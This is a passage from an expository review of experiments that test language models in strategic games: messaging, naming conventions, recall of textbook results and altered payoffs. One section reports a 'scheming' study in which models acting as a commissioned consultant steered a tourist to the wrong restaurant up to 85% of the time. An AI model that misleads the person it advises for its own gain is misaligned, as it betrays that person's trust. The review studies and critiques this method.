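For Falcon, facts about the sky worked as well as the partner's real message. The real message didn't help Gemma or Granite. Only Qwen gained clearly more from the real message than from the irrelevant facts, though those facts still produced more than half of the reduction.

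Lorè and colleagues emphasise a different comparison for Qwen, between the real message and irrelevant facts, both presented as coming from the partner. The difference is 21 points, but 8 of those arise because the facts made Qwen less stable than no message did. A partner who is asked for a message and replies that grass is green is behaving strangely, so some uncertainty about what he will do next is reasonable. The real message is only 5.5 points better than the same facts shown as unrelated text.

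Qwen's own message also worked as well as its partner's real one when the prompt attributed it to the partner. This suggests that Qwen needed a plausible message attributed to the other player, but not necessarily the one that player had written. But the two messages may often have been nearly interchangeable, because copies of the same model wrote both after the same history. The instructions also forbade players to disclose their actions or strategy, so the messages were vaguer than the announcements in Taylor and Bergen's games.

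The replay can't explain the whole effect of talking, because it removed only the latest message and left the earlier ones in the history, along with the steadier play that had followed them. Granite's switching fell by 73 points when entire games had messages, yet the latest message alone made almost no difference. The most useful condition to add would be a full ten-round game in which the players receive irrelevant text from the start.

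The earlier study also suggests that the content of messages matters less than it seems. When Lore and Heydari limited messages to a single word, play still became significantly more stable in 13 of the 24 combinations. When they thoroughly reworded the instructions without changing the game, Qwen's instability in the business story without messages fell from 0.41 to 0.13, about 70% of the reduction that messages had produced. But Granite was about as unstable after the rewording as before.

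Sampling noise is not the main cause of the instability either. Lore and Heydari repeated the experiment at temperature zero, where a model gives its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. Without messages, instability was 0.52 in 11 of the 12 combinations of Qwen or Granite with one of the six descriptions. The measure gives roughly this value when all players switch their choices together every round, since a smooth curve then misses each round by about half. Messages removed all of the instability in nine of those 11 cases and most of it in the other two.

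The best evidence that the models used the content of the messages comes from another test by Lorè and colleagues. They edited the history so that the partner had just chosen A or B, then showed a message in which he intended either to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or to prioritise his own score. After the partner had chosen A, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points compared with the friendly one. After B, it lowered expected switching by 24 points. Granite's response to the messages also reversed depending on what the partner had just chosen.

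This does not show reasoning about the other player's incentives. A selfish sentence after a cooperative action is an odd combination, and the mismatch alone might make a model less certain of its next move. The test also measured switching, not whether the model chose the better action. To show reasoning, the experimenters would have to vary the payoffs so that the same sentence is believable in one game and not in another, and check whether the model's choice changes.

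Lorè and colleagues also measured the average difference between two models' internal activity after the friendly message and after the selfish one, calculated separately for each model. They then removed that component whenever the model chose an action. In Qwen, removing it at one layer raised switching from 6% to 70%. Something in that component evidently matters for steady play, but the team didn't try removing a random component of the same kind, so the effect may not be specific to the messages.

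### Do the stories still matter when players talk?

Messages reduced the differences in stability between stories. For Qwen in the prisoner's dilemma, Lore and Heydari's measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.41 across the six descriptions without messages, and from 0.004 to 0.06 with them. But whether messages raised or lowered stability could still depend on the story. In the later study, the five combinations that became less stable with messages all involved friends or colleagues, and all came from Gemma or Falcon. At temperature zero, both models were perfectly stable in every story without messages, but became less stable among friends with them.

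Lore and Heydari suggest that friendly talk conflicts with a payoff table that rewards defection. That may be true of the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't explain all five reversals, because two occurred in Harmony, where friendship and the payoffs both favour cooperation.

A model can play consistently within each story but differently across stories. If GPT-4 played repeatedly at its rates in the 2024 charts, it would never switch actions in the business story and hardly ever in the friendly one, but its robustness score would still be 0.05. A message could therefore make a model steadier while fixing it on a different action in each story.

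Neither paper tabulates how often the models cooperated in each story with and without messages, so we can't tell from their tables whether talk makes the choice itself depend less on the story. An experimenter could find out by computing R across the six descriptions, once for the games with messages and once for those without. A higher R with messages would mean that talk made the models more consistent. They could also be consistent because they ignored the payoffs, though, and only games in which cooperation is the wrong choice could rule that out.

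### Messages made only of numbers

*When Numbers Start Talking* changed the vocabulary instead of the story. GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played against copies of themselves in the same four kinds of game. The prompt told each player whether it was cooperative or selfish, but not which the other player was. Depending on the arm, the players exchanged ordinary sentences, exchanged ten numbers each, or sent nothing. In some arms the numbers were not meant as messages, and the experimenters either asked the model for random numbers or inserted numbers from a random-number generator.

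The models often sent payoff values. In Harmony, where mutual cooperation paid 5, the number 5 made up 65% of everything GPT-4o sent in single-round games and 83% in ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the prompt presented payoffs as penalties, 82% of the numbers GPT-4o sent in single-round games were either 1, the penalty for mutual cooperation, or 0, the penalty for successfully betraying the other player.

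This echo nearly disappeared in GPT-4o when the experimenters, in one arm, asked for hexadecimal numbers, which use the letters A to F as extra digits. The game was unchanged, and its payoffs, which ran from 0 to 5, look the same in hexadecimal, so GPT-4o could have sent the same messages as before. Instead it sent strings such as "1A3", and the share of 5s in the single-round Harmony games fell from 65% to about 2%.

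Players who can't use words could use a payoff to name an outcome. In Snowdrift, mutual cooperation yields 3, and leaving the work to a cooperative partner yields 5. The most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o was ten 3s answered by ten 5s. The numbers carried information about the sender's assigned personality, which the other player didn't know, so they were not pure babbling, even though they didn't predict the sender's next action. In 18 of 50 Stag Hunt games, for instance, the cooperative player sent ten 4s and received ten 3s, then cooperated in nine and defected in nine.

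Some replies copied an elaborate pattern. In one prisoner's dilemma, the first player sent ten terms of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The second replied with the same sequence, shifted two places along, and defected. A model can recognise a famous sequence from memory, so this doesn't show whether it considered how its reply would affect the other player's choice.

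The experimenters checked whether the numbers influenced choices by testing whether a player's action was statistically associated with the most common number in the message it received. They ran this test on single-round games, separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. They found a significant association in 21 of 60 combinations when the numbers were sent as messages (chance would produce about three), and in none of 53 when the numbers came from the random-number generator.

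The same test found an association in 23 of 57 combinations when the models had been asked only for random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on a sender trying to communicate. Language models are poor at producing random numbers, and the regularities in those numbers may have been enough to influence the next choice.

An association also doesn't prove that a player was responding to its partner. Each player saw both its own message and its partner's before choosing, and both varied from one single-round game to the next, although the paper argues that only the received message did. The second player wrote its message after reading the first player's and often copied its pattern. If the first player's choice followed from the numbers in its own message, the choice would therefore be associated with the reply too. To rule this out, the experimenters could keep a player's own message fixed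 and change only the one it receives.

The results for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma are easier to interpret because defecting gives a selfish player a lower penalty whatever the other player does, so no message should change its choice. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 players cooperated 2% of the time after exchanging sentences and 53% of the time after exchanging decimal numbers. The robustness score for these two vocabularies is 0.72. Selfish GPT-4o players changed less and in the other direction, cooperating 14% of the time after exchanging sentences and never without messages.

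Even meaningless numbers could affect cooperation. Two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated 59% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters inserted random numbers, compared with 95% on average in the other arms. The presence of numbers probably caused the drop, since no test with inserted numbers found that it mattered which numbers were used in single-round games. This agrees with the replay results, in which irrelevant text also changed the models' choices.

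The experimenters left the games' names out of these prompts but kept the traditional stories, so the prisoner's dilemma still had two suspects in separate cells. The instructions for Harmony even stated that cooperating is always better. The models could therefore have recalled the games here too, and the differences between games may partly reflect the stories.

### A biased adviser in a restaurant story

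None of these games is a signalling game in the strict sense, because none has a sender who knows a fact that matters to the receiver. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) describes a game that does, and it closely resembles the case of the insurance adviser on commission. Maya, a restaurant consultant, advises Alex, a tourist who wants authentic food. She knows that the restaurant Luau is authentic and that Coco is not, but Coco pays her a 20% commission. The story presents the familiar conflict of interest without using game theory terms.

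GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each played Maya, who advised Alex, played by a model from a different developer. Pham varied how much Alex trusted Maya and whether the two could see a record of earlier consultations. Without instructions to mislead, the models differed widely in how often they recommended Coco. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate reached 85% when Alex trusted Maya fully and both could see the record.

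As with the insurance adviser, a test with a trusting client can't show whether the model reasoned about him or just followed the commission. The condition in which Alex only partly trusts Maya can't show this either, because if he follows her advice half the time, both recommendations are equally good for her.

Pham's formula for Maya's payoff also conflicts with the story. It is the Crawford–Sobel payoff, −(a − θ − b)², with a positive bias b. θ is 1 because the authentic restaurant suits Alex, and a is 1 if he chooses Luau and 0 if he chooses Coco. Maya gets −b² from Luau and −(1 + b)² from Coco, so Luau is better for her. The formula would favour Coco, as the commission does, only if b were below −½. A model would therefore recommend Luau if it calculated from the formula and Coco if it followed the story.

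Unlike the two studies of stability, which include neutral descriptions, Pham's set-up has no undisguised control in which a sender and a receiver face the same choice without restaurants or a commission. So we can't tell from the 85% whether the disguise made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more willing to mislead, less willing, or neither. A control would need to state Maya's payoffs in plain numbers that match the commission and keep Alex's level of trust the same. Running both versions again with Luau paying the commission would show whether the models follow the incentive or have simply learned what a consultant in such a story usually does.

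## Naming games and payoffs that contradict the known result

Bin Tareaf changed the incentives in several classic games, partly because of a dispute over one of them, the naming game. These games can show whether models follow payoffs or repeat known results, but none has an informed sender, so they can't show how a model would choose a message.

### How a group settles on a name

In the naming game, members of a group meet in pairs, and each proposes a name. Both earn points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Nobody sees the whole group or is rewarded for group-wide agreement. In the standard theoretical model, a speaker says a random word from those she remembers. If the hearer knows it, both forget all their other words; otherwise, he adds it to his own. Different pairs settle on different words at first, but eventually everybody uses the same one, which researchers call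 a convention.

The players of the aligned coin game face a similar problem when they can say only "triangle" or "square". In the naming game, though, nobody knows anything the others don't. Everybody also wants to match, so nobody has a reason to mislead or suspect the others.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game in groups of 24, with ten letters as the names. The prompt described a partnership game of 100 rounds with "Player 2", in which both players gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. It listed the letters in a new random order each time and gave the results of the copy's last five interactions. It didn't mention a group, although the copy's partner kept changing.

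The team tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and groups of each model settled on a single letter. So did groups of 200 and groups that could choose from all 26 letters. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won much more often than others. With all 26 letters available, however, A always won, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start.

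When the only options were Q and M, the groups still favoured one, although agents without a history chose each about half the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1 70B, where an agent that had said M and then Q, and had heard the other letter each time, chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters exchanged, it chose Q next only 45% of the time. They call the groups' preference a *collective bias*, since testing agents without a history would not reveal it. It still comes from how each agent responds to its history, which the group then amplifies.

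### The objection: models may know how the game ends

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The smaller one is that, they say, a line in the simulation code limits an agent to the last name that matched, which would make later matches trivial. In the published description, however, the language models see the full list of letters, and agents forget words only in the theoretical model. Llama 3.1 70B also repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time, so it still had an alternative. But the original team later defended the rule as a standard part of the game and did not deny applying it, so its role in the experiment remains unclear.

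Their main objection has three premises:

1. The models' training data contain the research on coordination games and conventions.
2. The models recognise this kind of game from the prompt.
3. They know what researchers say about it, namely that players should repeat a choice that worked and that play settles on one option.

If all three hold, a group would form a convention whether its members were adjusting to each other or reproducing what they had read, so an experimenter who sees only the convention can't tell which happened.

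To support the second and third premises, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and said a player should repeat a successful choice, but the models were less reliable about global convergence. In the answer printed in the paper, GPT-4.1 did not use the term "naming game".

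This probe tests recognition, so it can't show that the models used what they knew. The questions also make correct answers easier. The first suggests that a theory exists, and anyone who reads the payoffs can answer the second without having heard of coordination games.

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game would help, because replacing letters with unusual characters would leave its structure visible, and a completely new game would have no known human behaviour to compare the models with. The lack of a human comparison is a problem for researchers who use language models to simulate human societies, but it matters less for a test of reasoning in a signalling game, where the payoffs and the receiver's stated behaviour determine the best message.

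### The reply: nobody published the winning letter

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) first argue that the letters are interchangeable, so the models couldn't have learned from any publication which one to choose. The models therefore couldn't have recalled which letter would win, though they could still have recalled that some letter would.

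Their next argument is based on asking eight models, five times each, whether the game was against one player or a population. Every answer was one player. This is unsurprising, since the prompt says so, but it suggests that the models weren't drawing on naming-game research, most of which is about populations. The models' advice for two players, to lock in the first success, would also stop a group from agreeing, because different pairs would lock in different letters.

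Suppose every agent in a group repeats its letter after a match and adopts its partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent saying Q meets one saying M, they swap letters, so the number of Qs stays the same and the group never reaches agreement. Llama 3.1 70B followed this rule almost exactly after its first interaction, switching after 97% of mismatches. Its departures from the rule mostly favoured M, and these probably tipped its groups towards that letter.

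The same figures suggest that the model didn't account for its partner's reasoning. Each agent's prompt said that it would play Player 2 for 100 rounds. If Player 2 is a copy of the same model, both will usually switch after a mismatch and so mismatch again. At Llama 3.1 70B's switching rates, the two would match in the next round about one time in twenty, compared with half the time if each tossed a coin. Always switching makes sense if the partner repeats its choice, but the prompt gave no reason to expect that. This looks like first-order reasoning ("he said M, so I'll say M") that doesn't consider what the partner will conclude from hearing Q.

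Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested *committed minorities*, agents programmed to always promote a new letter. A large enough minority could overturn an established convention, and the team argues that models following a script would have kept to the old letter. This rules out a fixed script, but the models could still be following a remembered rule, such as copying their last partner. Under that rule, even one committed agent would eventually convert the whole group, because it changes other agents' letters and never its own.

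The size of the minority needed to tip the group is better evidence that the models weren't acting out what they had read about tipping points. A well-known experiment with people puts the tipping point at about 25% of the group, and models reproducing this result should have tipped near that figure. Instead, the share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B, and it also depended on which letter the minority promoted. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned its weaker letter with no committed agents.

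Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that a group reaches global order through purely local incentives, and they say it wouldn't matter if each agent had learned in training to repeat a successful choice. Barrie and Törnberg could therefore be right about the agents but wrong about the group. A signalling game has only one sender, so the question is how the individual model arrives at its choice, and the reply concedes a good deal on that question. It also mentions informal tests from early 2024 in which most models, when asked about their choices in a different game, the ultimatum game, gave answers that attributed those choices to existing literature.

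Since the dispute, *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025) has examined how the collective bias depends on group size, and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) has placed the players on networks. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses made-up five-character labels in a shuffled order and gives no reward. Barrie and Törnberg's models identified a coordination game from the payoff rules, which these experiments remove, but a model may still recognise that two speakers are trying to agree on a label.

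### Four versions of the same game

Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, tests for recall by changing the games. It covers five games, each with published human results, and the study tested twelve models in 9,115 runs. All twelve are *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and each can run on a single consumer graphics card. The largest has 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would play.

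Each game has four versions. C0 is the standard form. C1, a payoff-equivalent rewriting, has a new story and new action labels but the same payoffs. C2 changes the wording and shifts the numbers. C3 changes the payoffs so that following the published result is no longer advantageous. The next table gives the C3 change for four games. In the 11–20 game, each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives them. In the standard form, a player who requests exactly one point less than the other also gets a bonus of 20.

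| Game | Published human result | Change in C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation declines, and defection rises in the last round | Cooperating pays more in every round |
| Naming game | A convention always forms | Mismatches earn the reward |
| Ultimatum game | Responders refuse low offers | Refusing pays the responder 40 points |
| 11–20 game | The most common request is 17 | The bonus rewards asking for more than the other player, not less |

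SILICA also includes a recognition probe. The article reports the probe's results and the figures for C1 and C2 in a supplement. The main text concludes from them only that recognising a game did not predict any of the behaviour measured. This weakens the inference from "the model knows this game" to "the model is reciting it". With only twelve models, though, a link would have to be strong to show up. And if nearly all of them recognised a game, recognition couldn't explain why they played it differently from one another.

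Another condition named the game in the prompt. If models recite the published result when they recognise a game, naming it should push their choices towards that result, most visibly in C3, where following it lowers their score. The main text gives no figures for this condition, so it doesn't show whether naming a game changes how a model plays it.

The prisoner's dilemma gives clearer evidence of recall. In the ordinary repeated game, a player has a reason to defect in the last round because the other can't retaliate. C3 removes that reason because cooperating has the higher payoff in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final ones. Three of the ten models for which the comparison was possible showed this pattern. Arithmetic mistakes could occur in any round, but these defections came in the round where the ordinary game gives a reason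 to defect.

### When the order of two actions matters

SILICA also includes changes that shouldn't affect anybody's choice. In one, Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma prompt without changing any words or payoffs. Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points, from 85% of rounds to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 points.

A habit of favouring an action because of its place in the list would produce this drop. Neither reasoning nor recall explains it, because a model that works from the payoffs or remembers what to do in a prisoner's dilemma should make the same choice in either order. This makes experiments that use only one order harder to interpret. Lorè and colleagues, for example, always listed the cooperative action first.

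Presenting the same information differently usually had no detectable effect. When Bin Tareaf made changes of this kind, such as turning the game's history from a table into a narrative, behaviour shifted significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content of the instructions or the set-up, for instance by assigning a selfish personality or describing the actions in moral terms, shifted it significantly in 56 of 111. But a change in presentation could still have a very large effect. Phi-3 formed a naming convention in 90% of runs when a sentence described its personality and in none when a table gave the same description.

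Changes in content could also reverse a result completely. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention in the standard naming game but always did when given a selfish personality. An instruction to reason step by step lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 100% to about 1%. The model may have worked out that defecting pays more in a single round, or writing out the steps may have led it to repeat the textbook answer. Running the C3 version, in which cooperating pays more, with the same instruction could distinguish these explanations.

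### An offer of 37 when refusing pays 40

The ultimatum game gives the most detailed evidence on whether these models follow payoffs. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. A responder who refuses normally gets nothing, so one who cares only about points should accept any offer above zero. People often refuse offers below about a third of the total, and this threshold is widely published.

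In C3, the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so he should refuse an offer of 37 and accept one of 45. At exactly 40, either choice gives him the same number of points. A model that remembers the human threshold will also refuse very low offers and accept high ones, so only offers between about 30 and 40 distinguish it from a model that compares each offer with 40.

In the original design, each model received offers from copies of itself, and seven of the nine never received one in that range. The overall refusal rate therefore depended much on what the proposers offered. In the standard game, Qwen3-14B always offered 50, while Gemma 2 offered about 22 on average. If those offers stayed the same in C3, a responder who followed the payoffs perfectly would never refuse Qwen3-14B and would nearly always refuse Gemma 2.

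Bin Tareaf solved this by presenting every responder with the same nine offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), twenty times each, with the standard payoffs and with those of C3. Even when the offers are fixed, we can't identify a responder's rule from the overall rate. The next table gives calculated results for five simple responders in C3. Either choice counts as right when the offer is 40.

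| Responder | Offers refused | Overall refusal rate | Choices that fit the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the offer with 40 | 10 to 37 | 67% | 100% |
| Remembers a threshold of about a third | 10 to 30 | 44% | 78% |
| Refuses two offers in three at random | Any | 67% | 63% |
| Refuses everything | All | 100% | 78% |
| Accepts everything | None | 0% | 33% |

The responder that follows the payoffs and the one that refuses at random have the same refusal rate. Scoring each choice distinguishes these two, but it can't tell a remembered threshold from blanket refusal. SILICA classifies a model as following the payoffs if at least 70% of its choices fit them, and a model that had only memorised the human threshold would pass. Bin Tareaf therefore checks where each model stops refusing and whether that point moves when the payoffs start to favour refusing.

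| Change in the threshold when refusing pays 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Moves to the right place | R1-Distill |
| Rises, but not to the right place | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Falls | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B |
| Appears for the first time, near the human value | Qwen3-32B |
| Does not move | The three remaining models |
| No threshold under the new payoffs | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 8B |

R1-Distill refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted those of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even an offer of 10 when refusing would have paid 40. Qwen2.5-14B's acceptance threshold fell from 33 to 10 even though refusing had become more attractive. Mistral's fell from 50 to 45, which is closer to the right answer, but a reward for refusing doesn't justify accepting lower offers.

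The classification slightly underrates Qwen2.5-7B, whose threshold rose from 33 to 40. For Qwen3-32B, the article treats the threshold as the highest offer a model refuses. On that definition, 40 is as good as 37 because a model loses nothing by refusing an offer of 40, so two models reached a correct threshold rather than one.

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game, but in C3 it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf takes as a memorised boundary. This fits the human threshold well, but accepting 37 and 33 are also the two smallest possible mistakes, losing 3 and 7 points, so a model that compared the numbers carelessly might make them too. An experimenter could test the two explanations by raising the payoff for refusing to 60 points. A model with a memorised threshold would still start accepting near a third, while one that compared carelessly would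 refuse every offer on the schedule.

R1-Distill is the only one of the twelve models trained to reason at length. The Qwen3 models can also deliberate before they answer, but Bin Tareaf switched this off so that R1-Distill would be the only reasoning model in the comparison. The result suggests that deliberation helps a model respond to the payoffs it is given, but it comes from one small model that completed only part of the benchmark. Running Qwen3-32B with deliberation on and off would be a better test, because nothing else about the model would change.

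A responder in this game only has to compare two numbers and doesn't have to predict anything about the proposer, so success is not evidence of reasoning about another player. An experimenter could still use the method in signalling games to locate a sender's cut-off between "low" and "high".

### Shuffling the names

SILICA's naming game has the same group size, number of names and memory as the original. It records a convention once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions match, so the earliest possible point is the fiftieth interaction. Six models formed a convention at that point, while the theoretical model takes a median of 2,076 interactions. Full records survived for five of the six, and in all five, agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions. Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten.

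The agents agreed before they had any history, so they can't have been negotiating, but this doesn't show that they recalled the naming game. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that they were retrieving a shared answer, which seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg. However, every agent had seen the names in the same order, unlike in the experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, and the program substituted the first name whenever it couldn't read a reply. Agents that favoured the top of a list would have agreed just as quickly without knowing anything about naming games.

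Bin Tareaf noticed this while reading transcripts and ran the game again with eight models. This time each agent saw the names in its own random order, and a random name replaced any unreadable reply. The five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, and Gemma 2 needed 250 instead of 130. All six still settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself and not just for its position. Qwen2.5-7B formed a convention in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as with the fixed order.

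The article summarises this as a slowdown of 1.5 to 2.5 times in seven of the eight models. But it also reports that R1-Distill took no longer than before, which would reduce the count to six. The name R1-Distill chose did change, from A with the fixed order to E with the shuffled one.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents negotiate, and that the shared order hid this by letting them agree at once. On this account, a shared preference gives the group a head start, and the agents resolve the remaining mismatches by adjusting to each other. This is plausible, but the delay alone is weak evidence for it. Suppose each agent chose A 95% of the time and learned nothing. Two agents would match in about 90% of interactions, and any given stretch of 50 would have about a one in nine chance of meeting the 95% rule. Such a group could form a "convention" after a short delay by luck. Also, by the 75th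 interaction, each of the 24 agents has played only about six times, which leaves little opportunity to negotiate.

Names for which the agents have no initial preference would give better evidence. If the agents negotiate, different runs should then end on different names. Flint Ashery and colleagues came closer to this test, since they shuffled the letters from the start and, for some models, found no initial preference among the ten. Conventions also formed when they used random strings, selected because a model without a history chose them about equally often.

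SILICA does contain one clear example of agents adjusting to others. In a run with Qwen3-32B, six committed agents challenged a convention that all 24 had shared, and after 162 interactions had converted everyone else. Bin Tareaf offers this only as an illustration, because it is a single run of a model chosen for its reliable convergence. The benchmark could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range of 21% to 25%, which again suggests that the models weren't reproducing the published figure.

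Bin Tareaf was the sole author, and no independent analyst checked the code, though the code and transcripts are public. The mistake about negotiation came from a setup detail that none of the benchmark's planned variations covered, so other details like it may have gone unnoticed.

The C3 version of the naming game, which rewards mismatches, should be the clearest test. Agents who followed its payoffs would spread out over the ten names, since choosing at random would earn the reward nine times in ten. The article describes convention formation as its most robust finding, partly because it "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching". If this means that groups kept converging when matches no longer earned the reward, it is evidence of recall or habit, like the defections in the final round of the altered prisoner's dilemma, and a reason to trust the finding less.

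## Textbook games without messages: altered, generated and disguised

Rewriting a signalling game can change several things at once, including how hard the text is to read. Three experiments with simpler games help to separate the effects of these changes by altering only the names, the payoffs or the disguise. No player in these games sends a message or has private information, so the experiments can't show how a model would choose what to say.

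### The prisoner's dilemma with new names and new payoffs

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, much as SILICA altered its games. They tested models from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 (the latter two with and without extended thinking), DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large.

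In the prisoner's dilemma, they renamed the actions "stag" and "hare", changed the payoffs to those of a Stag Hunt, or did both. The table shows what a player earns in one round.

| Player's choice | Dilemma, other cooperates | Dilemma, other defects | Stag Hunt, other cooperates | Stag Hunt, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Defect (hare) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

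Defecting earns more in any single round with the dilemma's payoffs, but with the Stag Hunt's payoffs, cooperating earns more on average if the other player has more than a one-third chance of cooperating.

Each game lasted 16 rounds, and the prompt included the full history. One prompt simply asked for a move, another told the model to think step by step, and a third told it to consider several perspectives. The opponent was a copy of the model or one of four simple programs, and each pairing played five games. In further runs, the model's move was the majority choice among three sampled answers.

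The captions for two of the conditions appear to be swapped. In the results captioned as a change of names only, pairs of models that cooperated in every round earned 96 points each. The Stag Hunt's payoffs give that total, whereas the dilemma's give 4 × 16 = 64. The results captioned as a change of both names and payoffs show 64. The next table therefore assigns each set of results to the payoffs that its scores imply. Two sets have Stag Hunt payoffs, and the scores alone can't show which of them used the new names. The percentages are approximate because they are averages of rates that the paper rounds to the nearest tenth. They cover games between copies of the same model, without majority voting.

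| Model | Dilemma, usual names | Dilemma, "stag" and "hare" | Stag Hunt payoffs, set 1 | Stag Hunt payoffs, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 92–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Mistral Large | 86% | 57% | 69% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 18% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 12% | 7% | 67% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7% | 8% | 17% | 16% |

New names alone made a large difference only to Mistral Large, whose cooperation fell by 29 percentage points. If set 1 is the one with "stag" and "hare", the new names also lowered cooperation under the Stag Hunt payoffs, by 24 points for Mistral Large and 20 for Claude Sonnet 4. That would make sense if the word "cooperate" itself encourages cooperation.

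The new payoffs had their largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, which rarely cooperated in the dilemma but did so about 70% of the time with the Stag Hunt's payoffs. DeepSeek R1 mostly kept defecting, though both copies would have earned three times as much by cooperating. It may have been repeating the textbook answer to the dilemma, or it may have been cautious, since defecting is still the best choice if the other player defects.

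The older Claude models and Llama scored perfectly with the new payoffs, which Georgousis and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to incentives. But these models also cooperated with their copies in every round of the ordinary dilemma, so their behaviour didn't change with the payoffs. Against a program that always defected, they stopped cooperating within a round or two, so they did respond to the other player. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, would have given almost the same results, and a model could easily have remembered it.

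### Predicting a player who follows a pattern

One of the programs followed a fixed cycle and cooperated in half the rounds. With the dilemma's payoffs, a model can earn the maximum of 64 points against it by always defecting, without noticing the cycle. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and DeepSeek R1 averaged 60 to 64 points.

With the Stag Hunt's payoffs, the best choice is to match the other player's next move. A model that predicted the cycle perfectly would again earn 64, one that always cooperated would earn 56, and one that always defected would earn 48. Without majority voting, every model averaged between 41 and 54 under every prompt, less than it would have earned by always cooperating.

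This is the most relevant result for signalling games, because a sender also has to predict what another player will do. In the ordinary dilemma, defecting is the best choice in every round against this program, so a model can score highly even if it fails to predict the program's moves. Changing the payoffs so that the best choice depends on the other player's next move can reveal that failure. Predicting this program is still much easier than predicting a suspicious receiver, because the program's moves, unlike the receiver's, don't depend on beliefs about the model.

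The paper also measures how soon a model understands its opponent, but the measure is misleading. It is the earliest round from which the model earns at least as much as the opponent in 90% of the remaining rounds. Under either set of payoffs, a player who defects never earns less than the other player in that round, so a model that always defects is counted as understanding every opponent from the first round.

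The measure fails in the other direction too. Under the Stag Hunt payoffs, the program meant to play the single-round equilibrium seems to cooperate at random with probability one third. Every strategy then earns about 43 points on average, and the models score close to this. The models had no pattern to find, yet the paper treats their slow "comprehension" of this program as a sign of difficulty.

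### Rock-paper-scissors when one result counts triple

Georgousis and colleagues altered rock-paper-scissors by reversing which action beats which, tripling the stakes when rock meets paper, or doing both. The models played 24 rounds against copies of themselves or simple programs. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is to choose each action one third of the time.

Tripling those stakes has a surprising effect. If the other player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the average payoffs are

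rock: s − 3p

paper: 3r − s

scissors: p − r

In equilibrium all three expected payoffs are equal, which gives r = p = 1/5 and s = 3/5. Scissors becomes the most common choice, although the points it can win or lose have not increased. The study instead tests for a shift towards the actions with higher rewards. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who still chooses evenly, earning 2/3 of a point per round, but a player who shifts towards it moves away from equilibrium.

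Reversing the rules caused moderate problems for some models, mainly Mistral Large and to a lesser extent DeepSeek R1, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 were fairly stable. The tripled stakes were harder, and many models still chose almost evenly. Choosing evenly looks like the textbook answer, but a player who gave up on the calculation might do the same. Total scores near zero can't distinguish these explanations, because every strategy averages zero against an opponent at equilibrium. An experimenter would have to state how the opponent plays, as in the coin game, and check whether the model finds the best reply.

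In signalling games, words such as "honest" and "lie" could influence a sender as "cooperate" seems to have influenced Mistral Large in the renaming tests, so a prompt should describe the choice as saying "heads" or "tails". The models in those tests had up to 15 earlier rounds to learn from, while a sender in a one-round game has to work out the receiver's response from the description alone.

### Payoff tables that nobody has published

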